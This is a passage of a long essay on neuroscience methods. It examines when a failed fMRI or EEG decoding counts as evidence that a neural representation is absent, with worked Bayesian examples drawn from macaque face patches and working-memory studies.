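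Real cortex is more complicated than the model. Many neurons do not respond to a given pair of faces, blood vessels mix signals from neighbouring voxels, and noise is correlated between voxels. The model makes the clustering explanation plausible but does not confirm it. The data from AM are also hard to reconcile with this explanation. Clustering there was weak for both viewpoint and identity, and the neurons carried a great deal of information about identity, yet fMRI decoded only viewpoint. The explanation fits AL much better, but it rests on a comparison of two properties in three patches, and no one varied the clustering while holding everything else constant.

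### Human studies that decoded identity

fMRI can sometimes distinguish individual faces. Kriegeskorte, Formisano and colleagues (2007) found distinct patterns for individual face images in the human anterior inferotemporal cortex, near the front of the temporal lobe, but not in the fusiform face area. Axelrod and Yovel (2015), in *Successful Decoding of Famous Faces in the Fusiform Face Area*, obtained the opposite result. Their 17 participants viewed eight photographs each of two Israeli politicians, Benjamin Netanyahu and Shimon Peres. The researchers tested face-selective areas in the temporal and frontal lobes and the amygdala, and could tell the two men apart only in the fusiform face area.

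Each study therefore has a null result in roughly the region where the other succeeded. The two studies used different faces, and an area could in principle distinguish one pair and not another, but it is more likely that at least one of the studies failed to detect information that was present. Kriegeskorte and colleagues interpreted their own null result similarly. They thought that both regions probably contain information about individual faces and that it is more pronounced in the anterior one.

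The null result in the anterior temporal lobe also rests on less data than the success in the fusiform face area. Air-filled spaces near the front of the temporal lobe distort the scanner's magnetic field and weaken the signal. Axelrod and Yovel adjusted their scans to reduce this problem, but they still located the anterior face area in only 11 participants on the right and seven on the left, compared with 16 for the right fusiform face area. They also applied a strict significance threshold of 0.004 to correct for testing twelve regions, which guards against false positives but makes false negatives more likely. They did not conclude that the anterior areas play no part in recognition, and called for further studies of them.

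In *Hearing faces and seeing voices*, five participants identified four people by face, by voice or by both. Pattern analysis could distinguish the four people in some areas of every participant's cortex, although overall activity did not differ between these people anywhere in the brain. Similarly, Meyers and colleagues found that in macaque neurons, the total activity of a patch contained relatively little information and the pattern across cells contained the rest.

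Several differences could explain why decoding succeeded in these studies but failed in the macaque study. Axelrod and Yovel used famous faces, which people tell apart more easily than unfamiliar ones, and almost all their photographs showed the face within about ten degrees of straight ahead. The macaques saw unfamiliar men at angles up to full profile, so the decoder had to tell the men apart despite large changes in the image. The human participants also had to watch for repeated images, whereas the monkeys only had to keep their eyes on a spot. Human face neurons may be more clustered than those of macaques, but none of these studies tested that.

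Carlin's 2015 commentary on the macaque study focused on the species question. Turning a face upside down impairs human recognition more than turning other objects does, but researchers disagree about whether the same is true of macaques. Carlin argued that findings from macaque neurons need to be checked against measurements of human brains, and that fMRI pattern analysis appears to be sensitive enough to do this. The macaque result complicates such checks because, if an effect appears in macaque neurons but not in human fMRI, the two species may differ, or the human neurons that show the effect may be too scattered for fMRI to detect it.

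Neuroskeptic compares the problem to poor eyesight. Someone with poor eyesight may overlook scattered grains of sand but notice the same grains in a pile. The column concludes that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. The macaque study supports this conclusion for scattered codes, but supports it less well as a general claim, because the same scans recovered viewpoint in every patch. If viewpoint decoding had failed too, that would have been a reason to doubt that viewpoint had a strongly clustered code.

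### Noise and the wrong signal

An experiment can miss even a well-clustered code if the data are too few or too noisy. The same two macaques were also tested for adaptation, the tendency of neurons to respond less when a stimulus repeats. If an area contains neurons tuned to viewpoint, a block of faces seen from changing angles should evoke a larger response than a block seen from one angle, and the same logic applies to identity. Dubois found no effect of either property that was consistent across the two monkeys, although pattern analysis had already detected viewpoint in those patches. He considers the adaptation experiment underpowered and does not treat its result as a true negative.

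Noise can also be worse in some brain regions than in others. Dubois worked on a study of 41 epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains, in which neurons in the right amygdala responded more to pictures of animals than to pictures of people, landmarks or objects. He then showed pictures from several of these categories to healthy people in a scanner. He could decode the category almost perfectly from the ventral visual pathway but not at all from the amygdala. The success in the ventral visual pathway shows that the pictures and the analysis were adequate, but it is much weaker evidence that the method was sensitive enough in the amygdala, which is close to an area of signal loss and whose cells may be arranged differently. In the macaques, by contrast, the positive control came from the same voxels where decoding failed.

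The amygdala study also suggests that fMRI may track something other than the firing of neurons. In the scanner, faces strongly activated the amygdala on both sides of the brain, but the patients' amygdala neurons showed no preference for faces. One possible reason is that blood oxygenation reflects a region's input more closely than its output. Dubois checked this against slower electrical signals from the patients' electrodes, which should also reflect input, but they showed no strong response to faces either. The mismatch between the scans and the neurons remains unexplained, which leaves open the possibility that some codes carried by spikes produce no corresponding difference in blood oxygenation, however many trials a researcher collects.

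### Codes the decoder cannot fit

A linear decoder can fail on perfectly clean data if the code is nonlinear. Consider two neurons and two people, Anna and Ben, each seen in left or right profile. The first neuron fires for any left profile. The second fires for Anna from the left and for Ben from the right. Writing 1 for firing and 0 for silence, the responses are:

| | Left profile | Right profile |
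|---|---|---|
| Anna | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Ben | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

This is the exclusive-or problem, a standard example in the theory of classifiers. The two neurons' responses match for Anna and differ for Ben, so together they identify the person without error. But averaged over the two views, the response to each person is (½, ½). Every weighted sum of the two neurons therefore has the same average for Anna as for Ben, and a decoder that compares average patterns performs at chance. A straight boundary can classify at most three of the four cases correctly, by separating one case from the rest, and its advantage over chance shrinks as noise makes the cases overlap.

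A nonlinear decoder could solve the problem, for example by subtracting ½ from each of the two responses and multiplying the results. A linear decoder could also solve it if trained on one profile at a time. A researcher who pooled the views and got a null result might conclude that the neurons carry no information about identity, when they actually combine it with viewpoint.

Changes over time can have a similar effect. Suppose that a group of neurons fires more for Anna than for Ben during the first half second after a picture appears, then less during the next half second. fMRI is too slow to separate the two phases, so the difference cancels. MEG is fast enough, but the researcher has to train and test the decoder within the same phase. A decoder trained on the first phase and tested on the second would be wrong more often than right, and one trained on both together might stay at chance.

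Codes can also differ between people. Researchers usually train a separate decoder for each participant, so two people can have different patterns for the same face without affecting the result. Differences between people can cause problems in group analyses that test whether decoding succeeds at the same location in everyone. Dubois notes that these comparisons depend critically on how well the brains are aligned, and that standard alignment methods are imperfect. If ten participants each have a small area that carries the information, but the areas lie a centimetre apart, the group map may show no significant decoding.

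### The wrong question or the wrong place

Decoding can fail when the categories experimenters choose don't match the distinctions the brain makes. Neurons in AL, for example, clearly distinguish a profile from a frontal view but tend to respond similarly to left and right profiles. Researchers who showed only left and right profiles could easily find no difference and might wrongly conclude that AL does not represent viewpoint, when they had shown only that it does not separate those two views. The risk is greater for abstract properties, because researchers have less idea which contrasts the neurons distinguish. If they test only a few examples of a category, a null result may depend on which examples they picked.

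The information may also lie outside the voxels that the decoder received. Axelrod and Yovel searched the anterior temporal lobe with a searchlight, a small window that moves from voxel to voxel, to avoid depending on the borders of the face area. But their scans did not cover the front part of the lobe, so no analysis of them could have found information there. Using a larger region does not always help, because it adds irrelevant voxels along with relevant ones, and the classifier must estimate a weight for each from the same limited data.

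A researcher can address many of these problems one at a time by collecting more trials, trying a nonlinear classifier or searching more of the brain. But a more flexible classifier needs more data, and trying many analyses makes it more likely that one will succeed by chance, unless the researcher corrects for the number of attempts. These remedies might not have recovered face identity in the macaques, where the most likely obstacle was the arrangement of the cells.

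### The prefrontal cortex

These causes need not affect all parts of the brain equally. Attempts to decode information from the prefrontal cortex, which supports planning and flexible behaviour, have had mixed success. Bhandari, Gagne and Badre (2018) suspected that researchers were assuming, without testing it, that fMRI decoding works as well there as in the visual cortex. They used published studies to estimate the base rate of decoding for each region and found that it was significantly lower for the prefrontal cortex.

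The meta-analysis cannot show how much of the gap comes from the neurons and how much from the method. The prefrontal cortex might carry less information about the things experimenters test. Or it might carry a lot of information in a form that fMRI detects poorly. If neighbouring prefrontal neurons have unrelated preferences, their responses will cancel within a voxel, as identity responses probably do in AL. If many cells respond to particular combinations of a stimulus and a task, a linear decoder will miss some of the information, as with Anna and Ben. And if the layout of the code varies more between people in the prefrontal cortex than in the visual cortex, group analyses will miss more of the information there.

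The choice of experiments may also widen the gap. Studies of visual cortex often compare stimuli that look very different, whereas many prefrontal studies try to decode rules, goals or the contents of memory, which experimenters cannot control as tightly. A fair comparison would decode the same variable from both regions in the same people, alongside recordings from neurons. Publication bias may make the gap look smaller. Journals are less likely to publish null results, so published studies probably make decoding look more reliable than it is, perhaps most where failures are most common.

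Whatever the explanation, the finding means that researchers cannot assume a design with high sensitivity in the visual cortex will also have high sensitivity in the prefrontal cortex. A decoder's sensitivity is the probability that it will succeed when a representation it can read is present. Clear decoding of a stimulus from visual areas shows that the participants saw it and that the scanner was working, but not that the same analysis would have detected a prefrontal representation of it.

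## How far should a failed decoding lower belief that a representation is present?

Neuroskeptic's column on the macaque face patches concluded that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Douglas Altman and Martin Bland gave a 1995 paper the same title, and the phrase has since become a mantra in statistics and medicine, according to *Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024). Taken literally, it is false. Failing to find your keys after emptying a small drawer is good evidence that they are somewhere else, but failing to find them after glancing into a cluttered attic is hardly any evidence.

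The philosopher Elliott Sober examined the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009). He holds that an observation favours whichever of two hypotheses makes it more probable, so a null result is evidence of absence exactly when it is more probable if the thing is absent than if it is present. He therefore reads the slogan charitably, as a claim that absence of evidence is usually only weak evidence of absence.

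Sober's main example is the failure to find fossils intermediate between two species. If the species share an ancestor, intermediate forms once lived, but few organisms fossilise and palaeontologists find only some of the fossils. Finding none is almost as likely with a common ancestor as without one, so it counts only slightly against common ancestry. Sober also discusses Arthur Eddington's example of a fishing net with holes that let small fish escape. The net would catch no small fish whether or not the lake had any, so a catch without them is no evidence either way.

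Decoding can fail because there are too few trials or because the code is in a format that the decoder cannot detect. More trials could reveal the code in the first case, but not in the second.

### The likelihood rule

Suppose for now that the decoder could read the representation if it were present. Let s be its sensitivity, and let α be its false-positive rate, the probability that it appears to succeed when the representation is absent. A null result then has probability 1 − s if the representation is present and 1 − α if it is absent. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of each hypothesis after the result is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability it gave to the result. Dividing one by the other gives

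posterior odds of presence = prior odds × (1 − s) / (1 − α).

Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a representation is present and uses a test with a 5% false-positive rate. If the test's sensitivity is 0.2, a null result multiplies the odds of presence by 0.8/0.95, which lowers the probability to 46%. With a sensitivity of 0.8 the probability falls to 17%, and with 0.95 it falls to 5%. How far a report of "no significant decoding" should lower belief therefore depends heavily on the sensitivity of the test.

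Sensitivity can be low. For example, a decoder whose true accuracy is 60% might be tested on 40 independent trials with two equally frequent conditions. It must get at least 26 trials right to be significant at the 5% level, and it will do so only about 32% of the time. A null result would lower a researcher's belief that the representation is present from 50% to about 42%. Raising the sensitivity to 95% would require roughly 270 test trials.

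Accuracy also discards information that could help detect a representation. It records only whether each trial fell on the correct side of the boundary, so with 40 trials it can take only about 40 different values. Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2016), in *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection*, compared accuracy with direct tests of whether the average patterns differ between conditions. In simulations with 40 samples of 23 measurements each, the direct tests were more likely to detect a difference. They also calculated from earlier mathematical results that one common linear classifier needs at least 6.3 times as many samples as a classical test of means. That figure applies to large samples when researchers use half the data for training and half for testing, and cross-validation may do better.

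Accuracy is still useful despite this loss. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) proves that, under simplified conditions, the power of a test based on classifier accuracy improves with more data at the best possible rate and falls short of the optimum only by a constant factor. The paper warns that this factor may matter when samples are few, measurements are many and signals are weak. Most fMRI studies fit that description. A researcher who wants to argue for absence should therefore consider a direct test of the patterns as well, since a null result from a more sensitive test further lowers the odds that the representation is present.

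However, an experiment's sensitivity depends on how strong the signal is. A study with a sensitivity of 0.95 for a decoder with a true accuracy of 60% will usually miss one with a true accuracy of 52%. Pawel and colleagues therefore say that to interpret a null result, readers need to know both the study's power and the effect size its designers assumed. A claim of absence that doesn't state an effect size usually means only that any signal was too weak for that study to find.

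### When the decoder cannot read the format

The rule so far leaves out Eddington's net. Let q be the probability that the representation, if present, is in a format that this decoder cannot read from these recordings. Scattered neurons and nonlinear codes are among the possible reasons. In such a case the decoder performs as if nothing were there, and gives a null result with probability 1 − α. If the format is readable, the probability of a null result is 1 − s as before. The overall probability of a null result given presence is therefore

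q(1 − α) + (1 − q)(1 − s),

and this replaces 1 − s in the rule. The table shows the probability of presence after a null result, again starting from 50% with a 5% false-positive rate.

| Sensitivity to readable formats | q = 0 | q = 0.3 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 46% | 47% | 48% |
| 0.8 | 17% | 31% | 38% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 25% | 34% |
| 1 (unlimited data) | 0% | 23% | 33% |

The value of q hardly matters in a weak experiment, where a null result is uninformative anyway, but it matters more than anything else in a strong one. With q at 0.3, raising the sensitivity from 0.95 to 1 lowers the probability that the representation is present only from 25% to 23%. As the data grow without limit, the fraction in the rule shrinks to q, so a null result can never reduce the odds to less than q times their previous value.

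Replication has the same limit. Suppose two laboratories run the same experiment, each with a sensitivity of 0.95, and both get null results. Multiplying the two ratios together while ignoring q gives a 0.3% probability of presence. With q at 0.3, the probability is 23%, because a format that the decoder cannot read in one laboratory will also be unreadable in the other. After the first null result, a hidden format accounts for almost 90% of the remaining probability of presence, so trying a different method is much more informative than repeating the old one.

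The value of q also depends on which claim is being tested. It is zero for the claim that the information is linearly available in the recorded voxels, because a linear decoder could by definition read such information. It may be large for the claim that the neurons carry the information, as it evidently should have been for face identity in the macaque. The same null result can therefore be strong evidence against linear availability in the voxels but weak evidence against presence in the neurons.

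A failed decoding is weaker evidence against use than against presence, because a decoder will sometimes succeed on information the brain does not use. The more often this happens, the less a failure counts against use. Suppose that information the brain does not use is still present half the time, and keep q at 0.3 and sensitivity at 0.95. The probability of a null result is then 32% if the brain uses the information and about 64% if it does not. Someone who began at 50% should still give use a probability of 34%, compared with 25% for presence in the earlier calculation.

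None of these values for q comes from measurement, so researchers have to argue for the value they choose. The best argument is a set of comparable cases in which neuronal recordings have settled whether the information is present. Knowing how an area is laid out can also help. *Multi-Voxel Decoding and the Topography of Maintained Information During Visual Working Memory* notes that fMRI decoding may require large-scale maps. By that reasoning, q should be low for position in the primary visual cortex, which has a well-known map, and higher for an abstract rule in an area where nobody has found a map. The low base rate of successful decoding in the prefrontal cortex is less useful for estimating q there, because the information could be either absent or present but unreadable.

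### Non-significance, equivalence tests and Bayes factors

Most decoding papers report a p-value, the probability of an accuracy at least as high as the observed one if true accuracy were at chance. A small p-value is a reason to reject chance, but a large one can come either from a true accuracy at chance or from a study too small to detect anything higher, so it is not a reason to accept chance.

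Equivalence tests address this by requiring evidence that any effect is negligible. Before collecting data, researchers choose the smallest effect that would matter to them, and then test whether they can reject every effect at least that large. Lakens, McLatchie and colleagues present this method alongside Bayes factors in *Improving Inferences About Null Effects With Bayes Factors And Equivalence Tests*. For decoding, usually only the upper limit matters, since below-chance accuracy can't readily be interpreted as a weak signal.

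Suppose 20 participants have an average decoding accuracy of 51%, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The result is not significant (p = 0.19), and the 90% confidence interval runs from 49.1% to 52.9%. If the researchers had decided that only accuracies of 55% or more would matter, they could reject accuracies that high at the 5% level and call the result equivalent to chance. If they had set the limit at 52%, they could not reject every accuracy above it, and the study would be inconclusive.

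The hard part of an equivalence test is choosing the limit. Clinicians may be able to say when a benefit is too small to be worthwhile, but no theory specifies how accurately a classifier should decode a voxel pattern that matters to the brain. Decoding of motion, for example, was far less accurate in V5/MT+, which specialises in motion, than in the primary visual cortex. An equivalence test can show that accuracy is below 55%, but showing that a real representation would have exceeded 55% takes a separate argument.

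A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. If H₀ is the hypothesis of chance accuracy and H₁ is the hypothesis of accuracy above chance, then

BF₀₁ = P(data | H₀) / P(data | H₁).

A Bayes factor of 10 means that the data are ten times as likely under chance as under the alternative, and 1/10 means the reverse. It is the same kind of ratio as in the likelihood rule, but it uses the observed accuracies and not only whether they passed a threshold. Values near 1 mean that the data favor neither hypothesis. Researchers often treat values between 1/3 and 3 as insufficient evidence, as in the fMRI results of *Spatiotemporal characterisation of information coding in the multiple demand network*.

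Many results that look like evidence of absence when judged only by a p-value fall into that middle category. *Imaging object-scene relations processing in visible and invisible natural scenes* reports an attempt to decode whether an object fitted the scene around it. Decoding succeeded in several brain regions when participants could see the scenes and failed in all of them when they could not. But the Bayes factors for the invisible scenes were inconclusive, so the data did not support chance-level decoding either.

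Pawel and colleagues found the same problem in cancer research. A large project had repeated 15 experiments with supposedly null results, and it counted 11 as successful replications because neither the original nor the repeat found a significant effect. Equivalence tests with a generous margin confirmed only 4 of the 15, and in only one pair did both studies have Bayes factors above 3 in favour of no effect (5 and 4.1). Another of the 11 had such small samples that both of its Bayes factors were close to 1, slightly favouring an effect.

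To compute a Bayes factor, researchers must state what they expect if H₁ is true. Teichmann, Moerel and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirically Driven Guide on Using Bayes Factors for M/EEG Decoding*, worked out how to do this for recordings that track brain activity over time. They reanalysed MEG data from 18 people who had seen red and green shapes, and at each time point they compared the hypothesis that colour decoding was at chance with the hypothesis that it was above chance. They expressed the effect as δ, the average accuracy above chance divided by the standard deviation across participants.

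Their main recommendation is to leave a gap between the hypotheses. H₀ sets δ at zero, and H₁ covers only values of at least 0.5, with smaller effects more probable than larger ones. They chose 0.5 based on activity recorded before the stimulus appeared, when there was nothing to decode. In a set of earlier studies, the largest effect in that period averaged 0.39 and sometimes reached about 0.5. In their simulations without a gap, it was almost impossible to find substantial evidence for chance, even when the true effect was zero, because an H₁ that includes tiny effects predicts nearly the same data as H₀.

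The gap makes it possible to obtain evidence for chance, but that evidence favours chance only over effects of at least 0.5. If accuracies have a standard deviation of five points across participants, an effect of 0.5 corresponds to 52.5% accuracy. Data from a small but real effect can therefore support chance. When the true effect was between 0 and 0.5, the simulations tended to give inconclusive results in small samples, and in some cases larger samples did not help.

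Teichmann and colleagues also repeated their analysis on subsets of their data. With only 160 of the 1,600 trials per person, the evidence for colour decoding was insufficient even at the moment of best decoding, however many of the 18 participants they included. The colours were decodable, so the reduced analysis missed information that was present. With all 1,600 trials, the evidence was clear with far fewer participants. The researchers suggested collecting data until 80% of the time points had Bayes factors above 6 or below 1/6, and nine participants with 1,600 trials each would have been enough to meet that criterion.

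Several critics think that researchers read too much into Bayes factors that favour the null. *Bayes factors cannot provide evidence for the null hypothesis* argues that, with the usual default H₁, a Bayes factor can appear to support no effect when the data are consistent with a medium or large one. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, similarly complains that such a result may come from uninformative data. These are good objections to using a default H₁ without thought. They are weaker when researchers choose H₁ in advance to suit the kind of data at hand, as Pawel and colleagues recommend, though other researchers may still dispute the choice.

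Another criticism applies to any H₁. *Can Bayes Factors "Prove" the Null Hypothesis?* (2019) notes that a Bayes factor can strongly favor the null over H₁ even when both fit the data badly and a third hypothesis fits much better. Bayesian Spectacles' *The Butler, The Maid, And The Bayes Factor* accordingly recommends reading "supported the null hypothesis" as shorthand for supporting it over one particular alternative.

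In decoding, the neglected third hypothesis is that the representation is present in a format the decoder cannot read. This hypothesis and absence both predict chance accuracy, so no accuracy score can distinguish between them. Suppose a researcher gives absence a probability of 50%, a readable representation 35% and an unreadable one 15%, which is the earlier example with q at 0.3. A Bayes factor of 1,000 in favour of chance nearly eliminates the readable representation, but absence and the unreadable representation keep their ratio of 50 to 15, so the probability of presence is still 23%. A Bayes factor for chance therefore supports "not decodable by this method" but does not change q. The same limit applies to the Bayes factors of about 5 to 9 against prefrontal decoding of face orientation in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

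### Positive controls

Power calculations assume that the experiment worked. Researchers can check this with a positive control, such as viewpoint decoding in the macaques. They can't interpret the main null result if the control fails, but if it succeeds, they can rule out the faults that would have affected both tests.

This is one reason to plan controls before seeing the data. In a registered report, a journal reviews a study's design before the researchers collect their results. PCI Registered Reports, a service that reviews such plans, asks whether they include positive controls or other checks whose outcome does not depend on the hypothesis. PsychOpen, in its *Registered Reports* guidelines, asks for similar checks and at least 80% power in the main analyses. With 80% power, a researcher who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the representation was present should still put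 that chance at 17% after a null result, even if q is zero.

The same calculation can measure the benefit of a control. Suppose there is a 20% chance that some fault has ruined the recordings, and that sensitivity is otherwise 0.95. Overall sensitivity is then only 0.77, and with q at zero, a null result lowers the probability that the representation is present from 50% to 19%. If a control rules out the fault, the probability after a null result drops to 5%. With q at 0.3, the same control lowers it only from 32% to 25%, because the representation could still be in a hidden format.

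As a control, researchers often decode a different variable from the same region. *An ensemble code in medial prefrontal cortex links prior events to outcomes* reports that groups of neurons carried decodable information about an animal's previous trial, while decoding of its next choice was mostly at chance. The first result makes it unlikely that the recordings were too poor to decode anything, but it does not show that the decoder could have read a code for the next choice, which might involve other neurons or a different pattern over time. The researchers also tried to decode the position of a light on the next trial, which the activity could not yet carry because the position was random. This negative control tests for false positives, not missed information.

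The macaque face patches show how a control of this kind can mislead. A researcher with only the scans of patch AL could have decoded viewpoint as a control, failed to decode identity, and wrongly concluded that AL does not represent identity. Viewpoint decoding helped explain the failure only because researchers already knew from recordings of neurons that AL represents identity.

Researchers can also use a control variable to compare data quality between experiments. *Representation of color, form, and their conjunction* compares decoding in two fMRI experiments and reports that colour decoding did not differ significantly between them in any region, which suggests similar noise and data quality. This is a sensible check, but a non-significant difference is also a null result, so its value depends on how large a difference the comparison could have detected. Similar colour decoding also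 doesn't show that the method is equally good at decoding shape.

A closer control keeps the variable and region the same and changes the conditions. The study of invisible scenes tested regions where activity had differed between fitting and odd objects when participants could see them. The decoder could therefore read at least one code for that distinction in those voxels, but unseen scenes may still evoke a weaker or different pattern. Researchers can also add an artificial signal of known size to their recordings and check whether the analysis finds it. This directly estimates sensitivity in the actual noise, but only for the format of the signal they added.

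Activity alone is a much weaker control. *Decoding the neural mechanisms of human tool use* lists three possible reasons for chance decoding in a region. The region may not take part in the task, it may take part in both conditions without distinguishing them, or its patterns may differ in a way the classifier cannot detect. The selected regions were active during the movements, which makes the first explanation unlikely, but the third is difficult to rule out, according to the paper.

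### Hidden formats and testability

Allowing for q seems to make claims about representation untestable. Whenever a decoder fails, a defender of the representation can suggest that the code was in some other format. If that reply is always available, q is effectively 1. A null result is then just as likely with the representation as without it, so no decoding experiment could count against the claim.

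A theorist who discounts a failed decoding because the decoder probably could not have read the code should, in fairness, apply the same value of q to a success, which then provides less support. Suppose the probability of presence starts at 50%, sensitivity is 0.95 and the false-positive rate is 5%. With q at zero, a success raises the probability to 95%. With q at 0.9, a failure lowers it only to about 48%, but a success raises it only to 74%.

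But people can choose q after they have seen the result. Defenders should therefore specify the format in advance, and a measurement that could detect it. The macaque case meets this standard. If the neurons that encode identity are scattered, fMRI should fail and electrodes should succeed, and both happened. If recordings from a large sample of neurons had also failed, the scattered-neuron explanation would have lost most of its credibility.

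Researchers can also rule out alternative formats one by one, but only if a reply to the failed decoding specifies them rather than mentioning just "some other format". Suppose that the q of 0.3 consists of 0.2 for scattered neurons and 0.1 for a nonlinear code that is visible in the voxels. After a linear decoder has failed with unlimited data, the probability of presence is 23%. If a suitable nonlinear decoder then fails with ample data too, the probability falls to 17%, and adequate recordings from single neurons could remove most of the remaining probability.

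The requirement has a limit, because the brain may use a code that no one has thought of yet. Researchers who want to claim absence cannot set q to zero just because their opponents have failed to name an alternative. The possibility of an unnamed format is a reason to be cautious about claiming absence, and how cautious depends on how often such formats have turned up in similar cases. It is not evidence that the representation is present, so defenders of a theory that requires the representation need other evidence for it.

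## Were memories that could not be decoded held without activity?

Working memory is the ability to keep information in mind for a few seconds. If a person can answer a question about an item after a delay, the brain must have kept the information somewhere, even if no decoder finds it. Several laboratories failed to decode some remembered items during the delay, but they did not conclude that the memories were absent. Some concluded that the brain had stored them without sustained firing, an idea known as activity-silent working memory.

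### From one remembered item to two

Researchers had good reason to expect to be able to decode a memory. Harrison and Tong (2009), in *Decoding reveals the contents of working memory in early visual areas*, showed people two gratings and then told them which one to remember. Ritchie and colleagues note that information about the remembered stimulus stayed decodable from V1 for a long time. *Working memory signals in early visual cortex* (2024) reports a similar result for V1 to V3, with accuracy 12% above chance from five seconds into the delay until after the test began.

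A memory can be decoded without activity staying above baseline. According to *Does neural activity in human V1 persist during working memory*, a conference abstract, activity in V1 voxels that respond to the remembered location returned to baseline during the delay, while activity in voxels tuned to other locations fell below it. The difference between the two groups predicted how well decoding worked.

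The null results came from a task in which people memorise two items and then see a cue showing which one the first test will be about. After that test, a second cue selects either the same item or the other one. People therefore have to retain both items during the first delay but need only one for the first test. Researchers call the cued item attended and the other unattended.

LaRocque, Lewis-Peacock and Postle (2014), in *Multiple neural states of representation in short-term memory?*, review behavioural evidence that cued and uncued items are in different states. In Oberauer's experiments, people took about a second to set uncued items aside, and these items then stopped slowing responses to the cued ones. But even five seconds after the cue, people were slow to reject an uncued item when it appeared as a wrong answer.

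Lewis-Peacock, Drysdale and colleagues looked for these states with fMRI in *Neural evidence for a distinction between short-term memory and the focus of attention* (2012). They trained classifiers on a separate task in which people remembered one item at a time, then applied them to the delays of the two-item task. After the first cue, the classifier evidence for the uncued item fell to baseline, but it returned if the second cue selected that item.

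Since people still remembered the uncued item, it might have been stored in something other than activity. In 2008, Mongillo, Barak and Tsodyks had proposed that temporarily strengthened synapses could hold a memory. When a neuron fires, calcium builds up at the synapses where it signals to other neurons, and for a short time each further spike releases more transmitter. A group of neurons that has just encoded an item therefore has stronger connections than its neighbours, even after it stops firing. A burst of input to the whole network will then drive that group hardest and restore its pattern of activity.

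The extra strength fades. If u is the share of the available transmitter that a spike releases, U is its resting value and u₀ is its value when firing stops, then

u(t) = U + (u₀ − U) e^(−t/τ).

With τ at 1.5 seconds, as in the 2008 model, 51% of the extra strength is left after one second, 14% after three seconds and less than 1% after eight. To last longer, a memory stored this way would need occasional firing to refresh it.

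Scanners and scalp electrodes measure activity, not the strength of synapses, so this theory predicts a null result. But weak activity and an insensitive test would also produce one, so by the likelihood rule we cannot choose between the two explanations from a null result alone.

### Magnetic pulses and flashes

The synaptic theory also predicts that an input with no information about the item should make the item decodable again. Rose, LaRocque and colleagues (2016), in *Reactivation of latent working memories with transcranial magnetic stimulation*, tested this with a coil that induces a brief current in the cortex beneath it. They recorded EEG while people performed the two-item task. After the evidence for the unattended item fell to baseline, a single targeted pulse briefly raised it again.

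The pulse brought the item back and influenced memory performance only until the second cue showed that the item would not be needed again in the trial. In *Cognitive Control, Not Time, Determines the Status of Items in Working Memory*, Fulvio and Postle (2020) noted that the item had also been in memory for longer by then, which might have explained the difference, but they concluded from a follow-up test that time was not the reason. However, the samples were small. One of the 2016 experiments had six participants, according to Barbosa, Lozano-Soldevilla and Compte (2021), in *Pinging the brain with visual impulses reveals electrically active, not activity-silent, working memories*.

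A visual flash is a gentler way to disturb the brain. In *Revealing hidden states in visual working memory using electroencephalography*, Wolff, Ding and colleagues (2015) showed 24 people a high-contrast image, irrelevant to the task, while they held a single grating in memory. The brain's response to the image should depend on what the person is remembering, and the paper compares the method to echolocation. The study could not test for silent storage, because the grating remained decodable from the EEG voltage throughout.

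Wolff, Jochim and colleagues (2017) dealt with this in *Dynamic hidden states underlying working-memory-guided behavior*. In one experiment, 30 people saw two gratings and then a cue that allowed them to forget one. In the other, 19 people came for two sessions and had to keep both gratings, one for an early test and one for a late test. For each trial, the researchers measured how far the pattern across 17 electrodes lay from the average pattern for each orientation. A typical score for such data is

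score = −(1/J) Σⱼ dⱼ cos 2(θⱼ − θ),

where θ is the remembered orientation and dⱼ is the distance to the average pattern for the j-th of J evenly spaced orientations, θⱼ. The score is positive if the pattern lies closest to the averages for similar orientations, and zero if the distances do not depend on orientation.

Before the flash, the researchers could not reliably decode the grating that people were keeping for the late test, but after it they could. The grating that people were free to forget did not become decodable again.

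Neither the pulse nor the flash contains any information about the remembered item, so any such information decoded afterwards must already have been in the brain. These experiments are good evidence that the information was present despite the earlier null results. They do not show whether it was held in synapses or in activity too weak to detect.

The same ambiguity affects the original finding that an item becomes decodable again when a cue selects it. In *Restoration of fMRI decodability does not imply latent working memory states*, Schneegans and Bays (2017) simulated a location-recall task with a model that stores memories only through sustained activity. Reconstructions of the locations from simulated fMRI signals improved again after an informative cue, as they had in real experiments that other researchers took as evidence of latent storage. The model shows that this recovery does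 not require a silent store, though it does not show that the brain works this way.

### Unattended items in other regions

Christophel, Iamshchinina and colleagues (2018), in *Cortical specialization for attended versus unattended working memory*, suspected that earlier studies had failed to decode unattended items because they tested few people and analysed limited sets of voxels or electrodes. Those studies had also trained their classifiers on attended items, which would not help if the brain encodes unattended items differently. Christophel and colleagues scanned 87 people as they performed the two-item task with gratings, and analysed the eight-second delay after the first cue.

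In areas V1 to V4, the researchers found information about the attended grating (p = 0.0006) but not about the unattended one (p = 0.42), a significant difference. They write that if they had examined only visual cortex, they might have concluded that unattended memories are held without activity. But the intraparietal sulcus, in the parietal lobe, and the frontal eye fields carried information about both gratings (for the unattended one, p = 0.0008 and p = 0.0001, respectively). In the frontal eye fields, the pattern for the unattended grating was also similar before the cue and six to ten seconds after it, so at least part of the code there was stable.

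The inference from visual cortex to the whole brain therefore failed because the information was in other regions. Low sensitivity was probably also a problem. Dividing the reported t-values by the square root of 87 gives standardised effects of about 0.35 in the intraparietal sulcus and 0.41 in the frontal eye fields. With effects of that size, a study of ten people would get a significant result only about 26% and 33% of the time, respectively, even without correcting for multiple tests. If the probability that a region carries the information were 50% beforehand, a null result from such a study would lower it to between 41% and 44%. These figures assume the design of the 2018 experiment, and Christophel and colleagues warn that their own estimates for smaller samples do not transfer easily to other experiments.

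The null result in visual cortex is not firm. The decoding advantage for the attended grating came mainly from V1, and the tests for the unattended grating narrowly missed significance in V3 (p = 0.057) and V4 (p = 0.071). Christophel and colleagues accept that more sensitive methods might detect the unattended grating in visual cortex. They suggest that visual cortex keeps a precise copy of whatever the next test requires, while parietal cortex keeps coarser copies of both items. In support, people whose visual cortex held more information about the attended grating could discriminate smaller changes in orientation.

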